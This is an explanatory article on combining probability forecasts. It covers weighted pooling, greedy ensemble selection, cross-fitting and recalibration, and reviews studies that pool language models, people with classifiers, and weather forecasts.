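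Most software requires linear-pool weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which limits the effect of estimation error and often gives weak models a weight of 0. In a tutorial on predicting disease, *Super Learner* (2026) learns weights of 0 for a constant forecast, 0.685 for a penalised regression and 0.315 for a random forest. If the regression gives a patient 0.20 and the forest gives 0.40, the combined probability is 0.263.

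Letting the weights differ between classes adds parameters, which increases the estimation error. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* points out that this takes K(M − 1) free parameters for K classes and M models, which is 8 for its pool of three models and 44 for its pool of twelve. By the d/(2n) estimate, fitting 44 parameters to 1,000 cases would add about 0.022 to the log loss, although requiring non-negative weights makes the increase smaller.

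A compromise is to shrink the learned weights towards equality. In the second row of the table with 100 cases, the best mixture moves the weight only 29% of the way from 1/2 to the learned value. This gives an expected excess loss of 0.0003, against 0.0004 for equal weights and 0.0010 for fully learned ones. The right amount of shrinkage is unknown in practice, so one has to choose it by cross-validation. Wu and Griffin describe a version by Diebold and colleagues, who selected a few forecasters and shrank their weights towards equality. A simple average of a small, well-chosen group did at least as well as more complex schemes.

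### Greedy ensemble selection

Systems that automatically build classifiers for tabular data often choose the models and their weights together. The standard method, which Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2004, starts with an empty ensemble and at each step adds the model that most improves the ensemble's score on validation data. The same model can be added several times, and its weight is the fraction of steps at which it was added.

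With the two models from the second row of the table, the first step picks the better model, which scores 0.1000. The second step adds the weaker one because that lowers the score to 0.0995, whereas adding the better one again would leave it unchanged. The third step adds the better model again, which gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a score of 0.0991, almost exactly the best possible. Each step scores the whole pool, so a mediocre model can enter if it corrects the others' errors.

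*HAPEns* (2026) calls the method a widely adopted component of automated machine learning. It runs after training and needs only the stored validation forecasts. The ensemble in *TabArena* (2025) is built in 40 selection steps from a portfolio of 200 model configurations, so every weight is a multiple of 2.5%. The portfolio is chosen from results on other datasets, without using the current dataset's labels.

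Taking only a few steps of greedy selection acts as a mild form of shrinkage, but choosing among many models on a small validation set can favor those that scored well by chance. Suppose 200 equally good models have Brier scores near 0.1 and their forecasts typically differ by 0.1. On 1,000 validation cases, the luckiest model's Brier score would look about 0.004 better than it really is, which is more than good weights usually gain. *TabPack* (2026), which uses greedy selection to combine neural networks with different settings, warns that small validation sets may be a problem for this method. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) applied greedy selection to four model families on 45 datasets and found a few cases in which it chose the same model at every step. The ensemble is then just that model, and its forecasts need the same recalibration as any single classifier's.

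### Fitting everything without reusing data

A pool with learned weights and a map has three layers to fit, and each needs forecasts for cases that the layer below has not already fitted. Otherwise the lower layer looks better than it is, and the layer above trusts it too much. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend either separate splits or cross-fitting, which rotates the held-out part so that every case serves both purposes. If the models are cheap to train, cross-fitting goes as follows:

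1. Set aside a test set and leave it alone until the end.
2. Divide the remaining cases into five parts. Train every model five times, each time without one of the parts, and record its forecasts for that part.
3. For each part, learn the weights from the recorded forecasts for the other four parts and use them to pool the forecasts for this one. With equal weights, just average.
4. Fit the calibration map to all these pooled forecasts by minimising the log loss. Use a map with one to three parameters unless there are thousands of cases.
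5. Compare the plain average, the weighted pool and the recalibrated pool by cross-validation on the same five parts, and keep the simplest one unless another is clearly better.
6. Learn the weights again from all the recorded forecasts, retrain every model on all five parts, and apply the map to their pool.
7. Score the result once on the test set.

In step 3, the labels in the fifth part still slightly influence the weights, because the models that produced the forecasts for the other four parts were trained on the fifth. Removing this influence requires another round of splitting inside each fold, which is rarely worth the extra training.

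Step 6 also changes the models slightly, since they now train on 25% more data than the models that produced the recorded forecasts. Averaging the five copies of each model instead avoids the retraining, but makes the pool a little less confident than the forecasts used to fit the map. The copies share most of their training data and usually agree closely, so the effect should be small.

If training takes a lot of compute, as with large neural networks, a single held-out set that no model trains on is more practical. When the pool has only a handful of weights and one temperature, one can fit them all together on that set, because the expected excess log loss is still only about d/(2n). When greedy selection chooses among hundreds of models, it is safer to select on half of the held-out cases and fit the calibration map on the other half.

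When data are too scarce for a shared held-out set, Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose overlapping ones. Each network holds out its own cases and shares half of them with the next network, so every case trains some of the networks and neighbouring pairs can still be scored together. With 20% of CIFAR-10 held out, this lowered the ensemble's log loss from 0.145 to 0.142. The method is risky for ensembles whose members share most of their parameters, because one member's held-out cases can then influence it when the others train on them. In some of their tests with such ensembles, the validation scores were almost as good as the training scores, but the test scores were much worse.

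## Does combining help when models have complementary errors?

Combining helps when models have complementary errors, but the gain remains after recalibration only if the models contain different information about the outcome. If two models contain the same information and are miscalibrated in opposite directions, averaging them does roughly what recalibrating either one would do, and after recalibration the other model adds nothing. If they contain different information, combining them lowers the loss more than recalibrating either one could. Most published comparisons mix the two effects because they compare a fitted combination with unrecalibrated single models.

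### Opposite miscalibration

Suppose half of all cases have a true probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and two models separate the two groups perfectly. One is overconfident and gives probabilities of 0.06 and 0.94, while the other is underconfident and gives 0.33 and 0.67.

| Forecasts for the two kinds | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident model: 0.06 and 0.94 | 0.180 | 0.612 |
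| Underconfident model: 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.177 | 0.542 |
| Their average: 0.195 and 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Either model after recalibration: 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.500 |

The average beats both models by a wide margin, but a calibration map fitted to one model alone gets the same score (last row). The two models give identical forecasts after recalibration, so combining them then adds nothing. The average's better score in the first three rows is therefore not evidence that the models complement each other.

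Averaging has the advantage here of needing no labels, and its log loss is only about 0.00008 above the best possible. Temperature scaling fits one parameter on n calibration cases, which adds about 1/(2n) to the log loss, so it would need more than 6,000 cases to do better.

The benefit of averaging depends on luck, though. If the second model had also been overconfident, with forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90, the average would have had a Brier score of 0.174, worse than the second model's 0.170. Labels are needed to tell which case applies.

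### Different information

The earlier example, in which each forecaster sees only one of two fair coins, shows the other kind of complementarity. Both forecasters are already calibrated, so recalibrating either one changes nothing, but averaging their forecasts and then recalibrating the average lowers the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.125.

A general result covers both examples. Let S₁ and S₂ be the forecasts of two models. Let C₁ be the share of positive cases among cases with the same S₁, and C₁₂ the share among cases with the same pair (S₁, S₂). C₁ is model 1's forecast after ideal recalibration, and C₁₂ is the best possible forecast from S₁ and S₂ together.

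Take all the cases with one particular pair of forecasts. A share C₁₂ of them are positive. Someone who forecasts C₁₂ instead of C₁ therefore lowers the expected log loss on these cases by

C₁₂ ln(C₁₂/C₁) + (1 − C₁₂) ln((1 − C₁₂)/(1 − C₁)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. It is never negative, because the log loss is a proper score and C₁₂ is the true frequency in the group. It is zero only if C₁₂ = C₁. Averaged over all pairs, it equals

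I(Y; S₂ | S₁),

the conditional mutual information, which measures how much S₂ reveals about the outcome to someone who already knows S₁. So with ideal recalibration, the gain from adding model 2 to model 1 is exactly the information that model 2 carries about the outcome given model 1's forecast.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a more general version for nested levels of information and any proper score. For the Brier score, the gain is the average of (C₁₂ − C₁)². In the coin example, C₁₂ is always 0.25 away from C₁, so the gain is 0.0625, which equals 0.1875 − 0.125.

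A model's own miscalibration does not affect this result. If we distort S₁ with any function that keeps different scores different, the same cases still share a forecast, so C₁, C₁₂ and the gain do not change. The same is true of S₂. In the example with 0.06 and 0.33, each model's forecast determines the other's, so C₁₂ equals C₁ and the gain is zero.

### Models trained on the same data

"Different information" refers to the forecasts, not the inputs. Two networks given the same features can still complement each other, because each output discards some of the information in those features.

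Suppose that the true probability is 0.9 for half of all cases and 0.1 for the rest, and that each of two networks misclassifies 20% of the cases of each kind. After recalibration, each network forecasts 0.74 for cases it classifies as likely and 0.26 for the others, with a Brier score of 0.192. If the networks make their mistakes independently, they agree in 68% of cases. The right forecast is then 0.85 when both classify a case as likely, 0.15 when both classify it as unlikely, and 0.5 when they disagree. Combining the networks in this way lowers the Brier score to 0.165, even though they have the same features and training data.

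This explains why ensembles of identical networks gained so much in the image experiments described earlier. Training leaves random errors in each network, and a second network helps identify them. The gain shrinks as the networks' mistakes coincide more often, and vanishes when they always coincide.

### What the result does not promise

The conditional information limits how much combining can help, and a given pooling rule may achieve far less. Suppose that model 1 is calibrated and gives 0.2 or 0.8, while model 2 gives 0.2 or 0.8 at random. Model 2 carries no information, so the best combination ignores it and has a Brier score of 0.16. An equal average is 0.5 in half of all cases, which hides whether model 1 gave 0.2 or 0.8. Even after perfect recalibration, the average scores 0.205. The two models disagree half the time, yet combining them has no benefit, so disagreement alone doesn't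 imply that combining will help.

The result also assumes ideal maps. Real calibration maps contain estimation errors, and averaging can cancel some of them even if the models use the same information. If beta calibration corrects each model using its own 1,000 cases, each map adds about 0.0015 to the log loss, and averaging the two outputs roughly halves that. But a single map fitted to all 2,000 cases would reduce it just as much. If both models use the same calibration cases, the same chance variation in the labels affects both maps, and averaging cancels much less. Isotonic regression depends only on the order of the scores, so if the two models also rank the cases identically, it gives them identical probabilities and averaging cancels nothing.

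One can estimate the lasting gain by fitting two logistic regressions, one that predicts the outcome from model 1's log-odds and one that also includes model 2's, and comparing their log loss on new cases. Both regressions recalibrate model 1, so most of the difference comes from model 2's information. Estimating the extra coefficient adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, so with 1,000 cases model 2's information must reduce log loss by more than 0.0005 to be worth including. A small difference does not prove that model 2 adds no information, because a logistic regression can miss information that depends on the log-odds in a more complicated way.

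### Pairs of weaker language models

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of complementary forecasts. It examines whether two language models can together match a third that is better than either. The forecasts came from 30 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and June 2026. This benchmark collects questions about future events and scores the forecasts once the answers are known.

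Not every model answered every question, so Peng and colleagues sorted the 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18, each with more than 1,000 yes-or-no items in common. They randomly split each group's items in half, using one half to fit weights and the other to test. The model with the lowest Brier score on the test half became the group's benchmark, and they tried every pair of the remaining models in the group, 1,121 pairs in all.

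The main rule, learned linear pooling, combines two models' probabilities as w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, capped at 1. The weights must be non-negative but need not add up to 1. Learned log-odds pooling takes the same kind of weighted sum of the log-odds.

| Rule | Pairs that match or beat the best single model | Pairs within 5% of it | Pairs that match or beat both members | Groups with at least one pair that matches or beats the best single model |
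|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% | 11 of 16 |
| Simple mean | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% | 8 of 16 |
| Learned log-odds pooling | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% | 8 of 16 |
| Mean of log-odds | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% | 8 of 16 |

Learning the weights lowered the Brier score of the linear pool for 949 of the 1,121 pairs. Adding more models hardly helped, as learned linear pooling succeeded in 12 groups with three weaker models and in 11 with four or five. In nine groups with at least 4,000 shared items, learned linear pooling matched or beat the benchmark for 67% of pairs, compared with 12% for the simple mean.

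These figures show that two weaker models and some labelled data can sometimes replace the best available model, at least if nobody recalibrates that model first. But with learned linear pooling, a pair that cost less per input token than the benchmark matched or beat it in only 2 of the 16 groups. In one of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large together cost a third as much as Claude 3 Opus and had a Brier score of 0.152, against 0.180 for Opus. The figures do not show that the models complemented each other.

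The count of groups depends on picking the best pair after seeing the test results. A group of 18 forecasters has 136 eligible pairs, and the pair that scores best will look better than it is, because of chance. The 28.1% is more reliable because it counts all pairs. If anything, it is too low, because the benchmark was also chosen on the test half, so chance inflates its score too.

The learned weights recalibrate the forecasts as well as combining them. If the weights add up to 0.7, the pool lowers every forecast by about 30%, which corrects models that overestimate the probability of "yes". The weights of the best linear pair add up to between 0.66 and 0.79 in all nine of the larger groups, and also in the five original groups (of 16) that Peng and colleagues single out because pairs did especially well there.

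In the seven groups with models from late 2025 or later, by contrast, the weights add up to between 0.99 and 1.06, so the pool is close to an ordinary weighted average. Combining models helped little in these groups. In at least six of them, the best log-odds pair scored no more than 0.002 above or below the best single model, while the margin of error on each score was about 0.01.

The gap between the two learned rules fits this explanation. A log-odds pool without a constant leaves two forecasts of 0.5 at 0.5, whatever its weights, so it cannot correct a general excess of "yes" forecasts. A linear pool with weights adding up to 0.7 turns the same two forecasts into 0.35. In the group with Claude 3 Opus as its benchmark, linear pooling beat log-odds pooling for all 28 pairs and matched or beat the benchmark for 27 of them. Because almost every pair did this well, the particular combination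 of the models' knowledge is unlikely to be the cause.

Peng and colleagues also analysed finance questions separately. For finance, linear pooling matched or beat the benchmark for 81.9% of pairs, compared with 22.3% for politics. In one of the finance groups, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.54 and its partner a weight of zero, so the pool was Claude's forecast multiplied by 0.54. It scored 0.201 without using a second model. The benchmark scored 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 0.5.

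As a control, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each of the weaker models with Platt scaling on its log-odds and compared the best one with the benchmark and with the best pair. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the benchmark in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched or beat the best pair in only 2. They conclude that recalibrating individual models cannot generally explain the gains.

This control recalibrates the weaker models but not the best single model, so it cannot show whether a pair would still win if the best model were recalibrated too. The comparison with the best pair also favours pairs, because each group has many more pairs than single models and the winner in each case was chosen on the test half. Still, recalibration alone closed the gap in 7 groups, compared with 11 for the best pairs, so it accounts for a good part of the result.

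The random split is a smaller concern. Some ForecastBench questions combine two events, such as rain in both of two cities, or in one but not the other. Questions built from the same events have related outcomes, and the split could put them in different halves. But a rule with two weights cannot overfit much, and the patterns were similar in the analyses of finance and politics, which kept related questions together.

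### Larger pools of language models

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined 15 models' forecasts on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models ranged from small ones that run on a single computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Douven trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the models' probabilities for 160 questions and tested them on 94 later ones. Both had lower Brier scores than any single model and the mean, median, harmonic mean and log-odds mean of the models' probabilities. The logistic regression did about as well as the network, so a weighted sum was enough.

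Here too, the fitted rules could correct calibration errors that remained in the single models and the fixed rules. With 94 test questions, small differences between methods are also hard to tell from chance.

The study is more informative about contamination, where a model may have seen the answer to a question that was settled before its training data ended. The large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than the small local ones on all the questions, but only 8.9% better on questions settled after every model's cutoff. Contamination also distorts learned weights by rewarding memory that is useless for new questions. Douven's 160 training questions were exposed to it and the 94 test questions were not, so it probably made the learned rules worse.

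Aitchison and colleagues come closer to testing for different information, because they use plain averages without rescaling. Their best combination depended on Grok 4, a moderately accurate but unusual model. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points on their log score over the better of the two, while adding a model fine-tuned for forecasting gained about 2.7. However, they measured diversity by the distance between two models' probabilities, so models with the same knowledge but different levels of confidence also count as diverse. They did not recalibrate any of the five models first, so their results don't show how much of the 2.7-point gain would remain after recalibration.

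*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models and concludes that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The usual formula, M/(1 + (M − 1)r), where M is the number of models and r is the correlation between their errors, gives 1.2 for three models and approaches 1.3 only as M grows without limit.

But the correlation between errors understates how much a second model can add. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all forecasters, so every error includes the unpredictable part of the event. The two forecasters in the coin example have unrelated evidence, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.67. They count as 1.2 forecasters by the formula, but combining them well cuts the Brier score by a third.

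The evidence on whether pooling language models helps is mixed. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* found that the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people, but it used only 31 questions, too few to detect any but large differences. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that crowd strategies fail to make language models more truthful. It distinguishes between repeated samples of one model, an "inner crowd", and samples across several models. The successes it describes for taking many samples come from tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as proofs and code. In other tasks, agreement between models may reflect a shared mistake.

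### Adding a model to an existing forecast

The cleanest way to test whether language models help is to add their forecasts to an existing one. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) did this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* for 4,974 settled questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. They used four fairly small open models that had not seen the existing forecast.

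Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. Moving from g towards f by a fraction λ gives g + λ(f − g). Its Brier score is a parabola in λ, and the largest possible improvement is

M²/D, where M = E[(f − g)(g − y)] and D = E[(f − g)²].

The improvement depends on whether the disagreement f − g tends to be in the direction that corrects g's errors. The random model in the earlier example has a large D but an M of zero, so it adds nothing. A model that is much less accurate than g can still have a useful M.

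This formula does not separate the two kinds of complementarity. If g is the overconfident model with 0.06 and 0.94 and f the underconfident one with 0.33 and 0.67, the formula gives an improvement of 0.0196, which is all of g's calibration loss. A fair test would recalibrate g before the comparison, as Tiwari and colleagues did when they compared their combination with a recalibrated version of the existing forecasts.

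The method learns weights from questions that were already settled when each forecast was made. It fits one set of weights for all questions and one for each source. As more of a source's questions are settled, it moves from the shared weights towards the source's own, reaching the halfway point at 50 settled questions. It then recalibrates the result with isotonic regression.

The best of the four language models had a Brier score 24.9% higher than that of the recalibrated existing forecasts. Adding the models to those forecasts still lowered the forecasts' score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The baseline used Platt scaling and the combination used isotonic regression, but this difference explains little of the improvement. On the existing forecasts alone, isotonic regression scored 0.07556 and Platt scaling 0.07573, so the improvement would still be about 3.1% if both the baseline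 and the combination used isotonic regression.

So weak models can add information that better forecasts lack, but the absolute gain was only about 0.0025. It was larger for markets with few traders and crowds with few members, which probably leave more information unused. When the language models were shown the existing forecast before giving their own, the value of combining fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072, since a model that can copy the market's price adds less new information.

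The language models made their forecasts after the events, which is a possible weakness. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's stated cutoff to fall at least 31 days before the forecast date, but they acknowledge that some information about the outcomes may still have leaked into training.

### Combining people and models

People and image classifiers make different kinds of mistakes, so combining them may give a lasting gain. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) combines one person's label for an image with a classifier's probabilities. Because the person gives only a label, the method estimates from past images how often people choose label i when the true class is j. It multiplies this frequency by the classifier's recalibrated probability for class j, then rescales the results to sum to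 1.

Suppose there are two classes and people are right 95% of the time on each. If a person says "cat" and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.3, the combined odds of "cat" are 0.3/0.7 × 0.95/0.05 = 8.1, or a probability of 0.89. This calculation is equivalent to adding log-odds, so it assumes that the person's and the classifier's mistakes are independent within each class. Kerrigan and colleagues found only a weak dependence in their two datasets.

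| Error rate | Person | Classifier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| Distorted ImageNet photographs | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The gain also survives recalibration. This table shows the log loss for four classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 labelled images for fitting:

| Classifier | Uncalibrated | Recalibrated | Recalibrated and combined with a person |
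|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-164 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| PreResNet-164 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| DenseNet | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Recalibration lowered the log loss by 0.03 to 0.05, and adding the person's label lowered it by a further 0.06 to 0.21. The combination also has a lower log loss than the person's label alone. With an error rate of 4.62%, a forecast based only on that label would have a log loss of about 0.29 if the mistakes were spread evenly over the other nine classes. Its log loss would be lower if people mostly confused a few similar classes, but the mistakes would have to be heavily concentrated for it to match even the weakest combination.

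Calibrating the classifier before combining matters here, unlike with averaging, because multiplying odds uses the stated odds without correcting them. Kerrigan and colleagues showed this by varying a classifier's temperature, which doesn't change its accuracy. When the classifier was extremely overconfident, the combination made the same mistakes as the classifier, and when it was extremely underconfident, the combination made the same mistakes as the person. The error rate was lowest near the calibrated temperature. Ten labelled images were enough for most of the benefit, because the method used prior assumptions about how accurate people are and how overconfident networks tend to be. For ResNet-110, the combined log loss was 0.15 with ten images and 0.14 with 5,000.

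Both datasets consist of photographs of everyday things, which people recognise easily. Results are less favourable on harder questions. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) report that majority voting raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.61 for people and from 0.61 to 0.65 for language models. Simple averages of people and models had accuracies between those of the two groups. Mixtures did better than strong models alone only when their language models were selected for their score on a general knowledge test. The study measured accuracy, so its results do not show how the combinations would do on a proper score.

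### Combining weather forecasts

Weather services have combined forecasts for decades, and their models differ in identifiable ways. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of the first hard freeze of the autumn, defined as the first day with an average temperature below 0 °C, at 103 places in Norway and neighbouring regions. Farmers need such forecasts.

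Two forecasts are available on 1 October. A seasonal forecast from 1 September consists of about 50 simulations that run to the end of December. A subseasonal forecast from 30 September uses newer data, but it has only 11 simulations and ends in mid-November. The share of simulations in which freezing has occurred by a given date is a probability, so each date is a two-class problem. Cunen and colleagues average the Brier score over all dates.

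The month-old forecast still had some predictive skill, at least in combination with the newer one, even though the newer one starts from more recent weather. One likely reason is that estimating probabilities from a limited number of simulations makes them noisy. If the right probability is 0.5, the share of 11 simulations in which the event occurs has a standard error of 0.15, which adds 0.023 to the Brier score. With 50 simulations, the addition is only 0.005. No calibration map can remove this noise, because it differs from case to case, but adding a second forecast can reduce it.

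Cunen and colleagues compared the linear pool and the beta-transformed linear pool with two rules of their own. One of these, the Gaussian pool, resembles the formula of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar. It takes a weighted average of Φ⁻¹ of the two probabilities, subtracts μ, divides by σ, and converts the result back into a probability. Like the beta-transformed pool, it has three parameters, so it can correct the underconfidence of an average of calibrated forecasts, but it needs more past data to fit.

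Their other rule, hazard blending, has a single weight w and works day by day. It takes the simulations that have not frozen yet and estimates the chance of a freeze on that day as

(w × d₁ + (1 − w) × d₂) / (w × n₁ + (1 − w) × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of simulations without a freeze so far and d₁ and d₂ the numbers that freeze that day. If 5 of 40 seasonal and 2 of 8 subseasonal simulations freeze and w is 0.5, the estimate is 3.5/24, or 0.146. A plain average of the two rates would be 0.188, so the rule gives the larger set of simulations more influence. When the subseasonal forecast ends in mid-November, its counts drop to zero and the formula continues with the seasonal forecast alone.
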